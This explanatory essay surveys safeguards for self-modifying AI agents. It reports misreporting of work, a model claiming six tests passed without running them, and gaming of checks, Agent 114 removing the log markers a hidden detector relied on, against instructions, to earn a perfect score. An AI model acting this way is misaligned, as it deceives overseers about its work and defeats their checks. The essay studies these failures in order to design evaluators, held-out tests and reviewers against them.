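An agent produced by the Darwin Gödel Machine changed the measure of its own performance. This happened in an experiment where Zhang and colleagues used the system to correct a fault in agents that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input had grown very long, the model sometimes wrote out a command and its result as ordinary text without running anything. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed and explained what each had verified, but it had never run them.

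To detect this fault, the agent's code added markers to the log whenever the model used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. Each agent attempted three tasks. On each task, it could score up to 1 for a log with no imitations. Only if the log was clean could it score up to 1 more, for using a tool in every model call. The agent's score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

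| | Agent 96 | Agent 114 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| What it changed | Improved the logging, then removed invented tool results from the text | Stopped writing the markers |
| Effect on the fault | Partly corrected | Not corrected |

Agent 114 got its perfect score after only two modifications to the original agent. It had instructions not to change the markers, but it replaced them with a different log format. The detector looked for markers, found none and reported no imitations. Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking, which means raising the measured score without solving the problem behind it.

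Agent 96 made real progress, although one of its methods also edited the model's text after it was generated. Removing an invented test result keeps the agent from relying on it, but the model may still invent another.

While modifying themselves, the agents couldn't see the functions that checked for imitations. Zhang and colleagues found that objective hacking was more frequent when the functions were visible, but they give no rates. Hiding the functions therefore seems to have reduced objective hacking without preventing it.

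Selection may explain why an agent disabled a detector it couldn't see. An agent can do this by accident, for example while tidying up its log format. A comment in the new code describes the change as using a structured format instead of text markers, which fits either an accident or a deliberate trick. Either way, the change received the highest possible score, and the Darwin Gödel Machine is more likely to build on agents with high scores, so it can favour hacks even if no agent intends one.

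Agent 114 scored higher than the agent that had made progress, so the scores alone would have misled a reader. The problem was visible in agent 114's code. The system keeps every version and the changes that led to it, so the researchers could find the modification that had removed the markers.

### Higher scores and a weaker learner

A change can improve an agent's results now but make it worse at learning later. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies this possibility using a measure of capacity called the VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples to which an agent's possible prediction rules can assign every combination of yes-or-no labels. An agent with a VC dimension of 1,000 can fit some set of 1,000 examples perfectly even if the labels are random, so a perfect score on those examples wouldn't show that it had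 learned anything.

Wang and colleagues model an agent that changes its own design whenever it can prove that the change will immediately raise its utility. They show that the agent keeps a general guarantee of learning from enough data if and only if the capacity of every design it could reach this way stays within a single fixed limit. If its utility rewards a close fit to present data and even slightly favours extra capacity, the agent may expand forever. Each expansion raises its utility, but no amount of data is then certain to be enough for it to learn.

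This agent is more short-sighted than a Gödel machine, which compares the total future reward of switching with that of waiting. It would count the loss of learning ability against a change if its axioms let it predict the loss. Most current systems judge a candidate by its present score, so they are closer to the agent that Wang and colleagues describe.

One proposed safeguard is to accept a change only if it meets two conditions. The new version must reduce the error on separate validation data by more than a set margin, and its capacity must stay below a limit that depends on the amount of training data. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least a chosen amount τ, which also limits the number of changes. If the true error starts at 0.40, the lowest attainable error is 0.30 and τ is 0.02, the agent can accept at most five changes.

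Wang and colleagues report an experiment in which agents could expand their set of prediction rules. An agent with a limit on capacity accepted a few early changes and then stopped, while agents without the limit kept expanding and got worse on new data. The final test loss was 0.350 with the limit and 0.409 without it.

The safeguard may reject many useful changes. The required margin grows with the capacity limit, because the guarantee has to cover every rule the agent might adopt. Ignoring constant factors, a candidate must reduce the measured error by more than about 0.20 when the capacity limit is 100 and there are 10,000 validation examples. In return, the agent can reuse the same validation data for every change, as long as it fixed the limit and the margin before seeing the data.

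The theorem is about a guarantee for every possible distribution of data. An agent can lose this guarantee and still learn well from the data it gets, as large neural networks often do. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the risk builds up over hundreds of changes. One small experiment is limited evidence for that claim. For coding agents, they suggest tracking something simpler than the VC dimension, such as the number of functions in the agent's library, but this count may be only loosely related to how well the agent learns.

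### Safeguards and what they miss

A separate evaluator keeps the agent from rewriting its own score, which is why the Statistical Gödel Machine puts its evaluator out of the agent's reach. Agent 114 shows that this isn't enough if the agent produces the data that the evaluator reads. The detector's code was hidden, but the agent's own code wrote the markers that the detector looked for. It would be safer to record tool calls outside the agent, where the tools run. Separation also makes a low score harder for the agent to diagnose, because it can't see how the score was calculated, and it prevents the agent from repairing a faulty test. Nor does protecting the evaluator ensure that it measures the right thing.

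Held-out tasks can reveal that an agent has memorised answers or adapted to particular tests. *Reward hacking prevention*, Google Cloud's guide for users of AlphaEvolve, warns that this program-improving system may exploit rounding errors or leaked test data to get artificially high scores. It recommends checking the winning programs on held-out data after the experiment. Held-out tasks become less useful as a check if the agent keeps revising itself in response to them, so they can't guide its development.

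Held-out tasks don't expose a trick that works on every task. Agent 114 would probably have scored just as well on three new tasks, since its log would still have contained no markers. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested several ways of detecting such tricks in programming tasks where agents could easily write the expected answers into their code or edit the test files. A language model that judged the agents' work was highly effective in clear cases, and held-out tests added very little.

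Outside review, by a person or another model, can find problems that don't show up in any score. The detection system in *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* has GPT-5 analyse code changes and decides by majority vote. Each vote adds to the cost, and some warnings will be wrong. If 5 of 100 changes are hacks, and a reviewer catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the honest changes, it will flag about 14 changes, of which more than nine are honest. Someone has to examine all 14 or discard useful work. A reviewer based on the same model as the agent may also miss the same problems. Gabor and colleagues' result covers clear cases and doesn't show how well a judge handles ambiguous ones.

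When an agent wrongly keeps a failing design, code review can't catch the mistake because there is no change to review. A separate evaluator and held-out tasks will measure the agent's performance accurately, but they won't show whether another design could do better. The agent's owners could find out by giving an alternative design 50 of every 1,000 tasks. If its success rate were 20 percentage points lower than the agent's, about 10 fewer tasks would be solved. If the agent normally solved 60% of tasks and the alternative solved 90%, the difference would be obvious after 50 tasks. If the alternative solved 70%, the difference could easily be luck, and the owners would have to give it more tasks to find out.
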